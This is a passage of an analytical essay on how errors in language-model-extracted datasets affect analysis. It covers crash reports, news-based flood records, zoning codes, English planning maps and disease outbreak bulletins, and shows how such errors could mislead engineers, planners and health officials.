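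The six models answered between 25% and 43% of the time, and agreement on the answers they gave ranged from 88% to 95%. Models that answered less often tended to have higher agreement, so the agreement rates can't be used to rank them. On Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, the rule that always gives the same answer scored zero, the keyword search scored 0.264 and GPT-5.5 High scored 0.275.

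Results differed far more between fields than between models.

| Field | Lowest model | Highest model | Always giving the most common code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist involved | 58.2% | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Manner of crash | 53.4% | 78.8% | 54.5% |
| Type of intersection | 0.5% | 44.3% | 80.2% |
| Work zone | 0.2% | 9.2% | 97.9% |
| Road surface | 0.8% | 1.4% | 83.9% |
| Light | 0.5% | 0.6% | 55.3% |

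The narratives average 35 words, about the length of this invented one: "Vehicle 1 was northbound on Highway 9 when it crossed the centre line and struck Vehicle 2, which was southbound. The driver of Vehicle 1 died at the scene. A passenger in Vehicle 2 was injured." A reader learns how the vehicles collided, but not whether it was dark or the road was wet. Officers record those facts in separate boxes and have little reason to repeat them in the narrative. Bharati and colleagues suggest that the narratives usually omit them, but only as a hypothesis, because nobody labelled what the narratives contain. However, all six models answered "unknown" on light for 99.5% of the crashes, which would be surprising if the narratives usually mentioned it.

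A better prompt can't recover a fact that isn't in the text, but another source sometimes can. For example, the time of the crash and a table of sunset times would usually show whether it was dark, though not whether the street lights were working.

For some fields, an omission is informative. An officer who doesn't mention a work zone probably didn't see one. The keyword search relied on this for four of the six fields, filling in the most common code when no keyword matched. The models had instructions to answer "unknown" in the same situation, but they seem to have differed on when to apply them to intersections. GPT-5.5 High agreed with the database on intersections for 44% of crashes, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 agreed for 0.5%. Written rules about what an omission means for each field would remove much of this difference.

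The test may also understate what the models can do. The team uploaded a whole year's narratives at a time, about 500 on average, through the ordinary chat websites, and ran each year once. Sending the narratives one by one might give better results, particularly for Gemini's odd 58% on pedestrians and cyclists. The database is an imperfect standard too. The same officer may have written the narrative and filled in the boxes, so the same mistake can appear in both. The team had no independent labels to settle disagreements.

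### What happens when analysts drop the unknowns

Analysts often drop records with no answer and calculate percentages from the rest. This is safe only if the dropped records resemble the others, which seems unlikely for crash narratives.

About 84% of the Arkansas crashes happened on dry roads. If officers mentioned the surface in 1% of those crashes, because a dry road is unremarkable, and in 10% of crashes on wet, icy or snowy roads, a model that read every mention correctly would find about 35 dry crashes and 68 others. An analyst who dropped the crashes with no surface mentioned would then report that 66% of fatal crashes happened on wet, icy or snowy roads, when the true figure is 16%. Every value in the table would match the official record, but a highway department might still spend money on anti-skid surfacing it doesn't need.

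Publishing the answer rate for each field would warn readers about this. Breaking the rates down by police force and year would help more, because a force that starts writing longer narratives will seem to have more crashes involving whatever its officers now mention.

### When the narrative is right and the code is wrong

Official codes can be badly wrong too, and the narrative is often the only way to find out. Kentucky's crash form has a box for a secondary collision, which is a crash caused by an earlier one, such as when a driver runs into the queue behind it. Many officers ticked the box when one vehicle hit several things in a single crash. *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) reports that only 8% to 13% of the crashes officers coded as secondary in 2015–17 were secondary, and that officers left the box blank for many crashes that were.

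To find the real secondary crashes, the team looked for crashes that happened soon after another crash nearby, which on motorways and similar roads meant within 2 miles and 100 minutes. They kept the narratives that contained words such as "crash" or "wreck", and trained analysts read 16,656 of them. The analysts confirmed 3,803 secondary crashes, or 22.8% of the narratives they read.

Zhang and Chen then tested ten models on the 1,771 narratives from 2022, of which 437 described secondary crashes. RoBERTa, a small model they had trained on the analysts' earlier labels, was the most accurate. It found 390 of the 437 and wrongly flagged 38 others. Llama 3 70B, which was given only written instructions, missed 62 secondary crashes and wrongly flagged 62 others, so its total was correct even though one in seven of the crashes it flagged was not secondary. Gemma 3 27B found the most secondary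 crashes, 411, but flagged 581 in total, a third too many. Longformer, another small trained model, flagged 352. The choice of model could therefore have changed the state's count by more than 200 crashes.

These results depend on the filtering that came first. Kentucky has about 150,000 crashes a year. If RoBERTa were run on all of their narratives with the same 2.8% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 4,300 crashes and correctly flag the same 390. Its precision would be about 8%, no better than the officers' codes. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower, since most narratives don't mention another crash at all, but the test can't show by how much.

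Iowa's records have a similar problem with alcohol. In *Unlocking Insights Addressing Alcohol Inference Mismatch through Database-Narrative Alignment*, Bhagat, Kandiboina and colleagues (2025) trained a version of BERT to recognise narratives that point to drinking and ran it on 371,062 crashes from 2016 to 2022. It flagged 11,517 crashes, of which officers had coded 2,767 (24%) as unrelated to alcohol. For example, an officer may have written that a driver smelled of alcohol but never ordered a test.

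Some of the 2,767 mismatches are surely real omissions, but a large share could be false alarms, which makes the 24% figure uncertain. On a test set split almost evenly between alcohol and other crashes, the model correctly cleared 99% of the other crashes. The full database has about 360,000 crashes that didn't involve alcohol, and wrongly flagging 1% of those would produce 3,600 false alarms, more than all the mismatches the team found. The model must therefore have wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of them, but the team doesn't report having people read the mismatches.

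Bhagat and colleagues found a mismatch rate of 17% for fatal crashes and 32% for those with possible or unknown injuries. The rate was also higher in daylight, for drivers over 65, for crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, and in some counties. If officers do overlook drinking more often in daylight, the official data contain a differential error, and police who relied on them would concentrate patrols too heavily at night. But false alarms would produce part of the same pattern. Drinking is rarer among daytime drivers, so the same number of false alarms per thousand crashes makes up a larger share of the flagged crashes. Having people read a few hundred daytime and nighttime mismatches would show which explanation is right.

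The 24% also leaves out any crashes that officers wrongly coded as alcohol-related, because the team set aside every crash whose narrative the model classified as free of alcohol.

Using these models only to flag records whose narrative and code seem to conflict is safer than using them to fill in a database, as the Kentucky and Iowa examples show. A person can read the flagged records before anyone changes the official figure, and a false alarm adds a few minutes of reading.

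### Location errors and hotspot maps

Road agencies use crash maps to find hotspots, which are junctions and stretches of road with unusually many crashes. *Detecting High-Risk Accident Locations* distinguishes two errors. An agency can mistake a dangerous site for a safe one and do nothing there, or mistake a safe site for a dangerous one and waste money on it.

Newspapers rarely give the coordinates of a crash. *ALIGN* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2025) describes a system that locates crashes from Bangla news reports roughly as a person with a map would. A model picks out the road, landmark and district from the article and searches Google Maps for combinations of them. The system takes a screenshot of each promising result, and a separate program checks that the expected names appear on the map. The model then compares the map with the article. If no result fits, the system searches a 6-kilometre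 square around the nearest place it could identify. It repeats the whole process three times and compares the answers to catch locations that the model made up.

On 77 articles whose crash locations people had identified by hand, ALIGN's median error was 265 metres, and 90% of its locations were within a kilometre of the right place. An ordinary geocoder put only 44% within a kilometre, and its average error was 10.9 kilometres, compared with 0.6 for ALIGN. On 34 crashes with coordinates from the Dhaka police, ALIGN's median error was 334 metres. ALIGN used Gemini 2.5 Flash in these tests. With GPT-5-mini instead, its median error on the 77 articles rose to 895 metres, and it located only 67 of them.

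Crash locations with a median error of 265 metres are accurate enough to show which stretch of a highway is dangerous, but not to choose between junctions in a city. If a map counted the crashes within 250 metres of each junction, more than half of the crashes at a junction would fall outside its circle. A junction with ten crashes might show only four, and rank below a junction with six crashes that were easier to locate because their reports all named a well-known landmark. The people who located the crashes by hand differed by 108 metres on average, so the articles themselves limit how precise any system can be.

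Research on address geocoding has found that much smaller errors can cause problems. *Influence of geocoding quality on environmental exposure assessment of children* reports a median error of 41 metres and describes it as very high for a study of children living near busy roads. In general, location errors must be much smaller than the shortest distance in the analysis. *Modeling the probability distribution of positional errors incurred by residential address geocoding* cites evidence that even fairly small errors can change hotspot statistics, and that location errors make real clusters harder to detect.

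Scattered location errors make a hotspot harder to see, but a false hotspot can appear when errors place several crashes at the same point. When its other searches fail, ALIGN searches for larger and larger administrative areas and uses the first coordinates it finds. Several vaguely described crashes in one district could then get the same coordinates, and a hotspot program would mark that point as the most dangerous place in the district. A simple precaution is to record how precise each location is, such as "junction", "road" or "district only", and leave the least precise ones off the map.

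Crash locations reported by police can also be wrong. *Error Consideration for Geocoding Police Reported Collision Data in California* attributes the errors to causes that include human error in data entry and inaccurate street maps. South Carolina had officers mark crashes on an electronic map, which made the locations much more accurate, according to *Assessment of Crash Location Accuracy in Electronic Crash Reporting Systems*.

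### Choosing a remedy

To decide what to change at a dangerous intersection, an agency needs to know how the crashes there happened. Uddin, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2026), in *Crash Narrative-Guided Countermeasure Recommendation Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-5.5 to extract this information from reports of 312 fatal and serious crashes at 115 intersections in Florida. While reviewing its output, they found that many of the official crash types were wrong or listed only as "Other".

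In five crashes at one intersection, drivers turning left on a flashing yellow arrow, which lets them turn if the way is clear, failed to yield to oncoming traffic. In another three, someone ran a red light. The official code for a left-turn crash like these may be just "angle crash at a signalised intersection", so an engineer can't tell from the code what to fix.

Engineers compare remedies by their crash modification factors, which they multiply by the expected number of crashes to estimate how many would remain. Letting drivers turn left only on a green arrow has a factor of 0.239 for left-turn crashes, so if five were expected, about 1.2 would remain. Red-light cameras have a factor of 0.82, which would leave about 4.1. If the model had mistaken the flashing arrow for a red light, the agency might have bought cameras and prevented about one crash instead of about four.

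Language models sometimes misclassify how vehicles collided. In the Arkansas test, GPT-5.5 High recorded 18% of the official angle crashes as head-on and 9% of the official head-on crashes as angle crashes. Together, these disagreements would raise the number of head-on crashes by about 8% and lower the number of angle crashes by about 9%. Some of them may be due to errors in the official codes.

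Uddin and colleagues then had a model recommend the remedies. It suggested an average of 3.9 per intersection, of which 3.1 matched the team's own list. The team based that list on the same GPT-5.5 extraction and its own judgement, so the match shows that the system can imitate the team's choices. Only data from after the changes are made could show whether those choices prevent crashes.

### Before-and-after studies

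Analysts usually judge whether a road-safety change worked by counting crashes at the site before and after it, and wrong dates can move crashes from one period to the other. Dates that are off by only a few days affect the few crashes closest to the change, which makes little difference over a year. Larger errors, such as swapping the day and month or taking the year from another event in the article, distort the comparison more.

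Suppose crashes fall from 120 in the year before a safety measure to 80 in the year after, a drop of 33%. If 9% of each year's crashes are assigned to the other year, the dataset will show 116 and 84, a drop of 28%, and the measure will look somewhat less effective than it was.

News coverage of crashes can change when a road does. A new expressway attracts reporters, and for some months they may cover minor crashes they would previously have ignored. The dataset would then show more crashes after the road opened, and checking the extracted values against the articles would not reveal why. Comparing the road with similar roads that did not change helps only if press attention rose there too, so police or hospital counts for at least part of the period are a better safeguard.

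Severity needs particular care because fatal crashes are rare at any one site, so one error can distort a comparison. If a site had four fatal crashes before a change and two after it, the number fell by 50%. But if the model assigns a minor crash the death toll of an older crash mentioned in the same article, the second count becomes three and the recorded fall is only 25%. Injuries are even harder to classify because the line between slight and serious depends on who assesses them and how. In Britain, recorded serious injuries rose when police forces adopted new reporting systems, and statisticians now publish adjusted figures.

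## Datasets of floods, zoning rules and planning records

Unlike a crash, which happens at one point and one moment, a flood can cover a few streets for an hour or a province for a month. Each record in Groundsource, the flood dataset that Zlydenko and colleagues at Google announced in March 2026, therefore gives the outline of a place where the news reported flooding, with the first and last day of it. In *Dissecting Groundsource*, the independent analyst rdjarbeng (2026) counted 2,646,302 records in the released file, which goes back to 2000 and covers more than 150 countries.

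The team began with over 5 million articles about floods in 80 languages and machine-translated them into English. Google's language model Gemini classified each article as describing either a real flood, past or present, or only a warning, a policy meeting or a general discussion of risk. For real floods, it extracted the places and dates, using the publication date to work out relative dates. Google Maps supplied an outline for each place, and a program combined reports that matched in place and date. According to *Google Groundsource Explorer*, which summarises the team's preprint, the program then dropped every record that covered more than 5,000 square kilometres, measured more than 500 kilometres across or lasted more than seven days.

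Under these rules, the number of records depends partly on how precisely reporters describe places. One flood can produce 30 records if a newspaper names 30 flooded neighbourhoods, but none if it says only that floods hit a province of 20,000 square kilometres.

The area column is also easy to misread. It gives the size of the named place, not of the flooded land, so a flood in one street can have the outline of the whole town. rdjarbeng's guide, for example, wrongly describes the column as the extent of the flood. About 82% of the outlines are smaller than 50 square kilometres, but the average is about 142. The other 18% must therefore average at least 560 square kilometres and make up at least 70% of the total area, so the column's sum consists mostly of large administrative districts.

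### The check of 400 records

The team checked 400 randomly chosen records by hand. Both the place and the time were accurate in 60% of them. They judged 82% close enough for practical use, for example because the record had the right administrative district or a time within a day of the flood's reported peak.

With 400 records, the margin of error on the 82% is 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 400), or 3.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 86%. In the full file, the remaining 18% is about 476,000 records that miss even the looser standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 377,000 to 576,000. About 1.06 million records miss the stricter standard.

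A user can't find and remove the bad records, because the file has no confidence scores or links to the articles. The 82% may not hold in every region. If the sample had the same regional mix as the file, only about 17 of the 400 records came from Africa, and a figure of 82% based on 17 records would have a margin of error of 18 percentage points.

The team also checked Groundsource against the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), which the UN and the European Commission run. Groundsource contained between 85% and 100% of the severe floods that GDACS recorded from 2020 to 2026, with higher shares for the worst ones. Newspapers are most likely to report severe floods, and those years have the most online news, so the result is weak evidence of how well Groundsource covers small floods, such as a flooded underpass, or floods from earlier years, such as 2005.

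Some matches may also be coincidences, since the file has about 1,100 records for every day of 2024. *EuroFlood* (2026), an index of floods that satellites detected in Europe, compares how many of its floods match other flood records with how many would match by chance. River floods matched clearly more often than chance, but whether flash floods did depended on how the test defined chance. Groundsource is mainly for flash floods, so its matches need the same test.

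### What a planner could wrongly conclude

The Groundsource file looks like a history of flooding, and *Disaster risk knowledge*, a catalogue page from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), lists it as operational and global. A city engineer who finds it there may well count the records for each year or district, and rdjarbeng's figures show what such a count would produce.

| Period | Records | Share of the file |
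|---|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | 40,581 | 1.5% |
| 2010–2019 | 876,630 | 33.1% |
| 2020–2026 | 1,729,091 | 65.3% |

The second decade has almost 22 times as many records as the first. Between 2020 and 2024, the annual number doubled from 198,201 to 402,012. Zlydenko and colleagues attribute the increase to the growth of digitised news. Climate change may also have added some real floods, as rdjarbeng suggests, but the file has no information that separates the two causes. An engineer who read the counts as a trend in flooding could spend money on drains when only online reporting had increased.

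The usual remedies are to count only newspapers that published throughout the period, or to divide the number of flood reports by the total number of articles. Neither is possible with a file that doesn't name its sources. In the conference abstract *Groundsource*, Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a bias towards recent years but still propose the dataset for studying trends over time. They also propose it for studying the seasons in which floods occur, which is much safer because the growth of online news affects January and July about equally.

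The abstract describes an earlier version with about 800,000 events and an estimated precision of 75%. The released file is more than three times as large, so anyone who compared the two versions would see the number of recorded floods triple, even if actual flooding had not changed.

Comparisons between places have the same problem. Africa has about 17% of the world's people but 4.2% of the records, while Europe has about 9% of the people and 22.3% of the records, roughly ten times as many per person. Rdjarbeng points to the many African news outlets search engines don't index, the languages the system doesn't cover, and the importance of local radio, which leaves no text. When the same analyst extracted disease outbreaks from WHO notices, 50.7% of the events were in Africa. The two datasets cover different hazards, but they also draw on different sources, and a source that deliberately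 covers poorer countries will produce a very different map.

Satellites can fill some of the gaps. *EuroFlood* works best for river floods that spread over low-lying land and stay there. It can miss short floods in towns, which newspapers are more likely to report. A place that appears in neither source may still have flooded. Older archives aren't fully independent of the news. *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (2020) notes that the Dartmouth Flood Observatory draws on news and government sources, and that the amount of information about a flood doesn't always match its size.

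### Good enough to train a forecast

Google built Groundsource to train a forecasting model, and many of these faults matter less for that purpose. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes a model that combines weather data with facts about each place, such as its terrain and how built-up it is. The model estimates whether a flash flood is likely within 24 hours in squares of 20 by 20 kilometres. A flood recorded three kilometres from its true location will usually still fall in the right square. Scattered errors weaken the link between heavy rain and floods in the training data, but with enough records the model can still learn it. People can test the forecasts by checking whether floods follow the warnings.

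A drainage engineer needs to know which street floods, but each grid square of the forecast covers 400 square kilometres. The crash locations in the previous section were off by a few hundred metres, which was already too imprecise for choosing between junctions. If the city puts drains in the wrong district, it may not find out until the next severe storm.

Zlydenko and Cohen measured the forecast's precision against Groundsource. This comparison understates the precision, because a correct warning counts as a false alarm if no newspaper reported the flood. The team checked 100 warnings per continent by hand and found that many apparent false alarms had been real floods.

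Unreported floods can also make the forecast look better than it is. Suppose two regions each have 50 floods, and newspapers report all 50 in the first region but only 10 in the second, mostly in its largest town. A forecast trained on those reports treats the weather behind the 40 unreported floods as harmless. It warns of 40 floods in the first region and 8 in the second, all of them reported. Measured against the same reports, its sensitivity is 80% in both regions, but in the second it caught only 8 of the 50 actual floods, or 16%. Checking the warnings by hand wouldn't reveal this, because the missed floods have no warnings to check.

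Zlydenko and Cohen avoided part of this problem by measuring sensitivity against GDACS instead. By these measures, US National Weather Service warnings had a sensitivity of 22% and a precision of 44%, and the new forecast did about as well in many of the countries where floods are most frequent. But they could estimate sensitivity only for countries with at least ten floods in GDACS, and many African countries have too little independent data. A forecast for those countries needs local flood records, even if only from a few cities.

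### Reading zoning codes

Zoning rules are in some ways easier to turn into data than floods, because the text is the law itself and not a report about an event. But the text is long, and the rules refer to each other, which makes the work difficult. New York's code is 17.1 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 13 million words.

In *The Costs of Housing Regulation*, Bartik, Gupta and Milo (2026) used GPT-4 Turbo to answer 20 questions about the codes of nearly 6,000 American local governments. They split each code into short passages, ranked the passages by how closely they matched the question, and gave the model about 3,000 words of the best matches. They added steps for harder questions. For example, to find the longest frontage (the length of a lot's edge along the street) that a town requires, the model first listed the districts that allow single-family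 houses and then looked for the rule in each.

The team tested the system on 30 Massachusetts towns that it had not used to develop the prompts. It compared the system's answers with expert answers from the Pioneer Institute, a research organisation that had classified the rules of 187 municipalities around Boston, according to arpitrage's *Measuring Housing Regulations at Scale*. Accuracy averaged 96% on yes-or-no questions and correlation averaged 0.87 on numerical questions, but results for individual questions varied more than these averages suggest.

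| Question | Correct answers | Correlation with experts | Squared error relative to guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the town allow apartment buildings? | 100% | | |
| Does it allow apartments above shops? | 96% | | |
| Does it allow townhouses? | 90% | | |
| Does it cap building permits or require phasing? | 90% | | |
| How many zoning districts does it have? | | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| What is its lowest minimum lot size? | | 0.92 | 0.16 |
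| What is its longest required frontage? | | 0.70 | 1.16 |

A value above 1 in the last column means that giving every town the average frontage would have produced less squared error than the model did. In a separate check of 30 Californian municipalities, however, a law student judged the model's frontage correct in 80% and wrong in 10%, with the rest ambiguous. Both results can hold if the model usually reads the rule correctly but occasionally makes a large error. This is likely because the question is about the largest frontage requirement in a town, so one misread district can replace the right answer if the misread number exceeds the others. A question about the lowest minimum lot size has the same problem.

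The 96% figure is probably slightly too high. The Pioneer answers dated from 2004, so a law student reviewed the cases where the model's answers differed from them, corrected the outdated answers and set aside the ambiguous cases. Nobody reviewed the cases where the answers matched, so any shared mistake counted as correct.

The model made six false positives and six false negatives across all the yes-or-no questions, and Bartik and colleagues see no obvious bias in this. But as with the cyclist crashes, false positives can still inflate the total for a rare rule. Nationally, the model found a permit cap or phasing rule in 17% of municipalities. In the test, it wrongly reported such a rule in 2 of the 21 towns without one and missed it in 1 of the 9 towns that had one. If the same error rates applied nationally, the true share would be about 9%. Because the test included only 21 towns without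 the rule, the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 30%, so the true share might be close to zero or as high as 18%.

Some errors arise because, for yes-or-no questions, the model was prompted to assume that a town has no relevant law if the passages contained none. For apartments above shops, it had to answer "no" if the passages didn't mention homes and businesses in the same building. If the search misses a passage that allows these apartments, the dataset records a ban that doesn't exist. The model wrongly answered "no" for one of the 16 test towns that allow them. The national dataset shows a ban in 37% of municipalities, so a few percentage points of that may be false bans.

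Much of the accuracy came from people's work on the questions. GPT-4 Turbo got 83.5% of the yes-or-no answers right with the Pioneer Institute's original questions and no further help. Rewording the questions raised this to 86.0%, adding notes on what each rule means and how to treat borderline cases raised it to 93.9%, and breaking the questions into steps raised it to 96.7%. Current models are much stronger and may not need the steps, but they will still need the notes, because someone has to decide, for example, what counts as a townhouse.

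A model-built dataset that contains errors is often still more accurate than the realistic alternative. The team compared its data on the highest minimum lot size with official map data for 63 Massachusetts towns. When the towns were sorted into four size bands, the model placed 49 correctly, while the Wharton survey, which asks local officials, placed 32 correctly.

The datasets also leave out many places. Bartik and colleagues had codes for 25% of American municipalities, mostly the larger ones. Counting townships too, these places hold 63% of the people who live under a local government, with shares ranging from 46% in the Midwest to 80% in the West. *Zoning in American Cities* (2025), a study of whether zoning reforms make a difference, covers 2,723 places whose codes appear on one website, Municode. Bartik and colleagues used Municode only for places they couldn't get from another publisher,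 Ordinance.com. Municode supplied their codes for 54% of the relevant population in the South but only 1% in the Northeast, where they found some of the strictest rules. A dataset that relies on Municode alone could therefore miss many strict towns. Both teams collected their codes in 2023, so a town that has changed its rules since then still appears under the old ones.

### From a misread lot size to a housing shortage

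In one of the 63 Massachusetts towns, the model recorded a highest minimum lot size of at least two acres where the official data gave less than half an acre. In another, it made the opposite mistake. An error of that size in one town barely changes a national average, but it can affect that town's decisions.

Planners use minimum lot sizes to estimate how many homes the rules allow, which they call zoned capacity. *Housing Potential Common Data Model and City Digital Twin* (2026) includes a rule from Halifax, Canada, that someone extracted by hand. It requires each lot in the "RR" zone to be at least 5 acres. Halifax has separate bylaws for different areas, each with its own zones. A model could find the right zone name in the wrong bylaw and return a different minimum lot size.

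Suppose a town has 400 acres of empty land where each house needs its own lot of at least 5 acres. Ignoring roads, the land has room for 80 houses. If the model records the minimum lot size as 1 acre, the estimate rises to 400. A town that needs room for 300 houses would conclude that its rules already allow them and leave the zoning unchanged, although it is 220 houses short.

Such errors don't cancel out even if the model overstates lot sizes as often as it understates them, because capacity is the land area divided by the minimum lot size. With a true minimum of 1 acre, 400 acres have room for 400 houses. If the model records a minimum of 0.5 acres for half the towns like this one and 1.5 acres for the other half, the estimates are 800 and 267 houses, an average of 533. The average capacity is a third too high even though the average lot size is correct.

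Researchers also use capacity figures. In *Built out cities?*, Monkkonen, Manville and Lens measure how strict Californian cities are by the total zoned capacity that the cities report. If a city took its figure from the misread table, that city would look five times as open to new housing as it is.

### Old planning maps in England

Extract is a tool that turns scanned planning documents into digital records for English councils. It handles documents on conservation areas, which protect the character of a neighbourhood, tree preservation orders, which protect particular trees, and Article 4 directions, which require planning permission for changes that normally don't need it. Like Groundsource, it uses Gemini. Google's *UK government harnesses Gemini to support faster planning decisions* reports that Gemini reads handwritten notes and poor-quality maps as well as printed text.

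Extract finds the map in the document, matches it to a modern map, traces the marked shapes and converts them to coordinates. This takes about two minutes on average, compared with 15 minutes to two hours by hand. The housing ministry opened it to every council in June 2026. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) reports that 50 planning authorities had used it on more than 1,000 documents within a few weeks.

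The government's AI team, i.AI, built Extract with the ministry and has measured the tool's errors throughout. During development, the team tested each change on old documents paired with their modern data (MHCLG, *Extract using AI to unlock historic planning data*, 2025). For *Extract evaluation*, it compared the tool's drafts with 413 records made by hand.

| Document type | Documents tested | Estimated share with a good map | Already on the national platform |
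|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation areas | 211 | 81–89% | 86–88% |
| Article 4 directions | 80 | 40–58% | 18–30% |
| Tree preservation orders | 122 | 58–72% | 16–20% |

Extract does best on conservation areas, but councils have already published most of these. By the evaluation's estimates, they make up only about 1% of the remaining backlog, while tree orders make up more than 90%. The conservation documents in the test were also mostly recent appraisals, whose maps are easier to match than old ones. All 413 documents in the test already had digital records, and those that nobody has digitised yet may be harder for Extract to process.

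Extract also gives different results on different runs. When i.AI ran the whole test three times, the draft was good every time for 64% of documents, poor every time for 22% and mixed for 14%. (The evaluation's text puts the mixed cases at about one in five, but its table gives 14%.) A council that tries a few documents could easily get a misleading impression. An official in Stoke-on-Trent, quoted in the ministry's announcement, found the data "100% accurate" on a small sample, but in i.AI's user tests Extract failed to locate a tree order map from the same city because the map had no road names or addresses.

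Extract did better than people at recording dates. In the test of tree orders, it recorded the date correctly in 93% of cases, while the existing records had the correct date in 66% and mostly left it blank in the rest. A comparison that treated the existing records as the truth would have counted many of these improvements as errors.

### When a boundary is wrong

For conservation areas and Article 4 directions, a map counts as "good" if it overlaps the hand-drawn area by at least 80%, measured as the area the two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a conservation area contains 1,000 evenly spread homes, and Extract draws an outline of the right size but slightly displaced. At exactly 80% overlap, the outline leaves out 111 homes and includes 111 that don't belong. The standard for tree orders allows a tree to be up to 10 metres out, which is far enough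 to put it in the neighbour's garden.

Owners in a conservation area need permission for some work, such as adding cladding or enlarging a roof, that owners elsewhere can often do without it. Extract's records feed the national Planning Data Platform, and tools such as PlanX use planning data to give applicants automatic guidance. If nobody corrected the displaced outline before it reached the platform, the owner of one of the 111 omitted homes could be wrongly told that a roof extension needs no permission, build it, and face an order to remove it. An owner whose home was wrongly included might apply and wait for permission that the law doesn't require.

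Planning officers are supposed to be the first to catch errors in Extract's drafts. I.AI concluded that the tool is "not suitable to be an automated solution", and it takes officers through each part of the draft with the original document open beside it. MHCLG's *Extract* (2026) says that officers will confirm the data before anyone relies on it for a decision. Checking and correcting a good draft took 5 to 20 minutes in user tests. I.AI estimates that councils would save 40% to 55% of their time overall, but has low confidence in this figure because few people took part.

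The success rates in the table are for drafts that an officer has not yet corrected. Homeowners are affected by the errors that remain after correction, and the evaluation doesn't report how many there are. To measure this, a second officer would have to redraw a random sample of finished records without seeing Extract's outline.

The remaining errors will matter more as other software starts to use the records. *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026) describes a separate system, now on trial, that helps officers decide planning applications. Its national launch is planned from 2027. The ministry expects Extract's data to help make such tools possible. Camden in London is one of the three councils testing the new system. Extract failed to draw the boundary of Camden's Regent's Canal Conservation Area on a map that showed two conservation areas and several colours of building.

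## Datasets of outbreaks, deaths and patients in public health

An outbreak bulletin may give a dozen case counts, which can be new or total, suspected or confirmed, and for one district or the whole country. A model that turns bulletins into a table has to pick the right one. Health ministries can use such tables to decide where to send vaccines and when to warn travellers, so a wrong number could do harm within days.

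WHO has published more than 3,000 Disease Outbreak News reports since 1996. ProMED, which the International Society for Infectious Diseases runs, has issued more than 66,000 posts since 1994. At the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Consoli, Markov and colleagues (2024) tested models on both sources in *Epidemic Information Extraction for Event-Based Surveillance using Large Language Models*. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (Consoli, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) describes a later dataset of about 2,900 records, built from the WHO reports and updated daily.

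Three open models each extract the disease, country, date, and numbers of cases and deaths from every report, and the dataset records the majority answer. If two models extract 15 cases and the third extracts 17, the dataset records 15. The team tested this on 171 reports that experts at Germany's Robert Koch Institute had already entered in their database.

| Field | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
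|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 98.8% | 93.1% | 96.2% |
| Date | 92.8% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Disease | 79.4% | 98.8% | 85.1% |
| Confirmed cases | 78.8% | 59.1% | 65.8% |

(The F1 scores for disease and cases don't match the precision and sensitivity beside them, which give 88.0% and 67.5%.)

Counts scored far worse than names, and they were already harder to extract before language models. In *EventEpi*, Abbood, Ullrich and colleagues (2020) tried picking whichever disease, country or number a report mentioned most often. This gave the right disease 88% of the time and the right country 85%, but never the right number of cases. A report on cholera in Niger will repeat both names but may give the case count only once, among many other numbers.

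The JRC models are small or old. Current ones would surely do better, but they would need clearer instructions, because the published prompt doesn't specify whether to record new or cumulative cases, or whether to count suspected cases. The scores are also hard to interpret, because the team treated each field as a yes-or-no question about whether the information was there and doesn't explain how it scored a number that was present but wrong. It had no labels for deaths and assumed that death counts would be about as accurate as case counts.

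A high score on 171 reports can also hide an error that affects a single country. In the JRC dataset, the Netherlands has 108 records of avian influenza, more than Egypt, while Indonesia isn't among the ten countries with the most records. For *The World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News*, Carlson, Boyce and colleagues (2023) built a database by hand from the 2,789 WHO reports published between 1996 and 2019. They found 123 reports of influenza A in Indonesia, and the Netherlands isn't in their top ten. The most likely cause of the difference is the step in the JRC's process that merges different names for one country. This step treats two names as the same if a program scores their similarity above 0.8, and it may have recorded Indonesia as the Netherlands, its former colonial ruler. A map of bird flu made from this dataset would probably place more than a hundred Indonesian reports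 in Europe.

### False surges

A model can also copy a number correctly and still create a false surge in the data. *Measles resurgence in Bangladesh in 2026* (Das and Tanny, 2026) compiles the Bangladeshi government's daily measles bulletins for April 2026. On 30 April, the government reported 84 confirmed cases in the previous 24 hours, and 5,028 confirmed and 37,131 suspected cases since 15 March. If a model recorded new confirmed cases on most days but the running total on 30 April, the dataset would show 5,028 new cases that day instead of 84, about sixty times the correct figure.

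Adding up running totals also inflates the count. The bulletins of 2, 22 and 30 April gave totals of 585, 3,934 and 5,028 confirmed cases. A program that treated these as three separate groups of patients would report 9,547 cases, almost twice the true figure. Adding up the totals in the nine daily bulletins from 22 to 30 April would give more than 35,000.

Mixing suspected and confirmed cases distorts comparisons between places. By 22 April, the Dhaka division had 6.6 times as many confirmed cases per person as Barishal, but only 1.4 times as many suspected cases. Unequal access to testing could explain part of the difference between these ratios, since a division that tests few people will confirm few cases. Rajshahi had more cases than Barishal by either measure. But if a model recorded Rajshahi's 871 confirmed cases and Barishal's 1,783 suspected ones, Barishal would appear to have about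 twice as many and could wrongly get vaccines first.

The JRC dataset probably contains errors of this kind. Consoli and colleagues compared its yearly case counts for MERS, a respiratory disease, in Saudi Arabia with WHO's counts of confirmed cases. The regression slope would be 1 if the two series matched, but its 95% interval was 0.10 to 0.62. The team suggests that WHO's early reports mixed possible and confirmed cases in 2013, when the epidemic was starting. This can't be the whole explanation, because the interval without 2013 was 0.30 to 0.69, still well below 1. Repeated running totals may also contribute to the mismatch.

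Repeated reports inflate the number of outbreaks as well as the number of cases. The JRC dataset has 201 records of MERS in Saudi Arabia, many of which must be updates on the same epidemic. Carlson and colleagues found 14 WHO reports of unidentified haemorrhagic fevers that described eight events, so counting reports would overstate the number of events by 75%. WHO also published one influenza update twice, on consecutive days in May 2009. The hand-built database doesn't link updates to outbreaks either, and the team lists this as future work.

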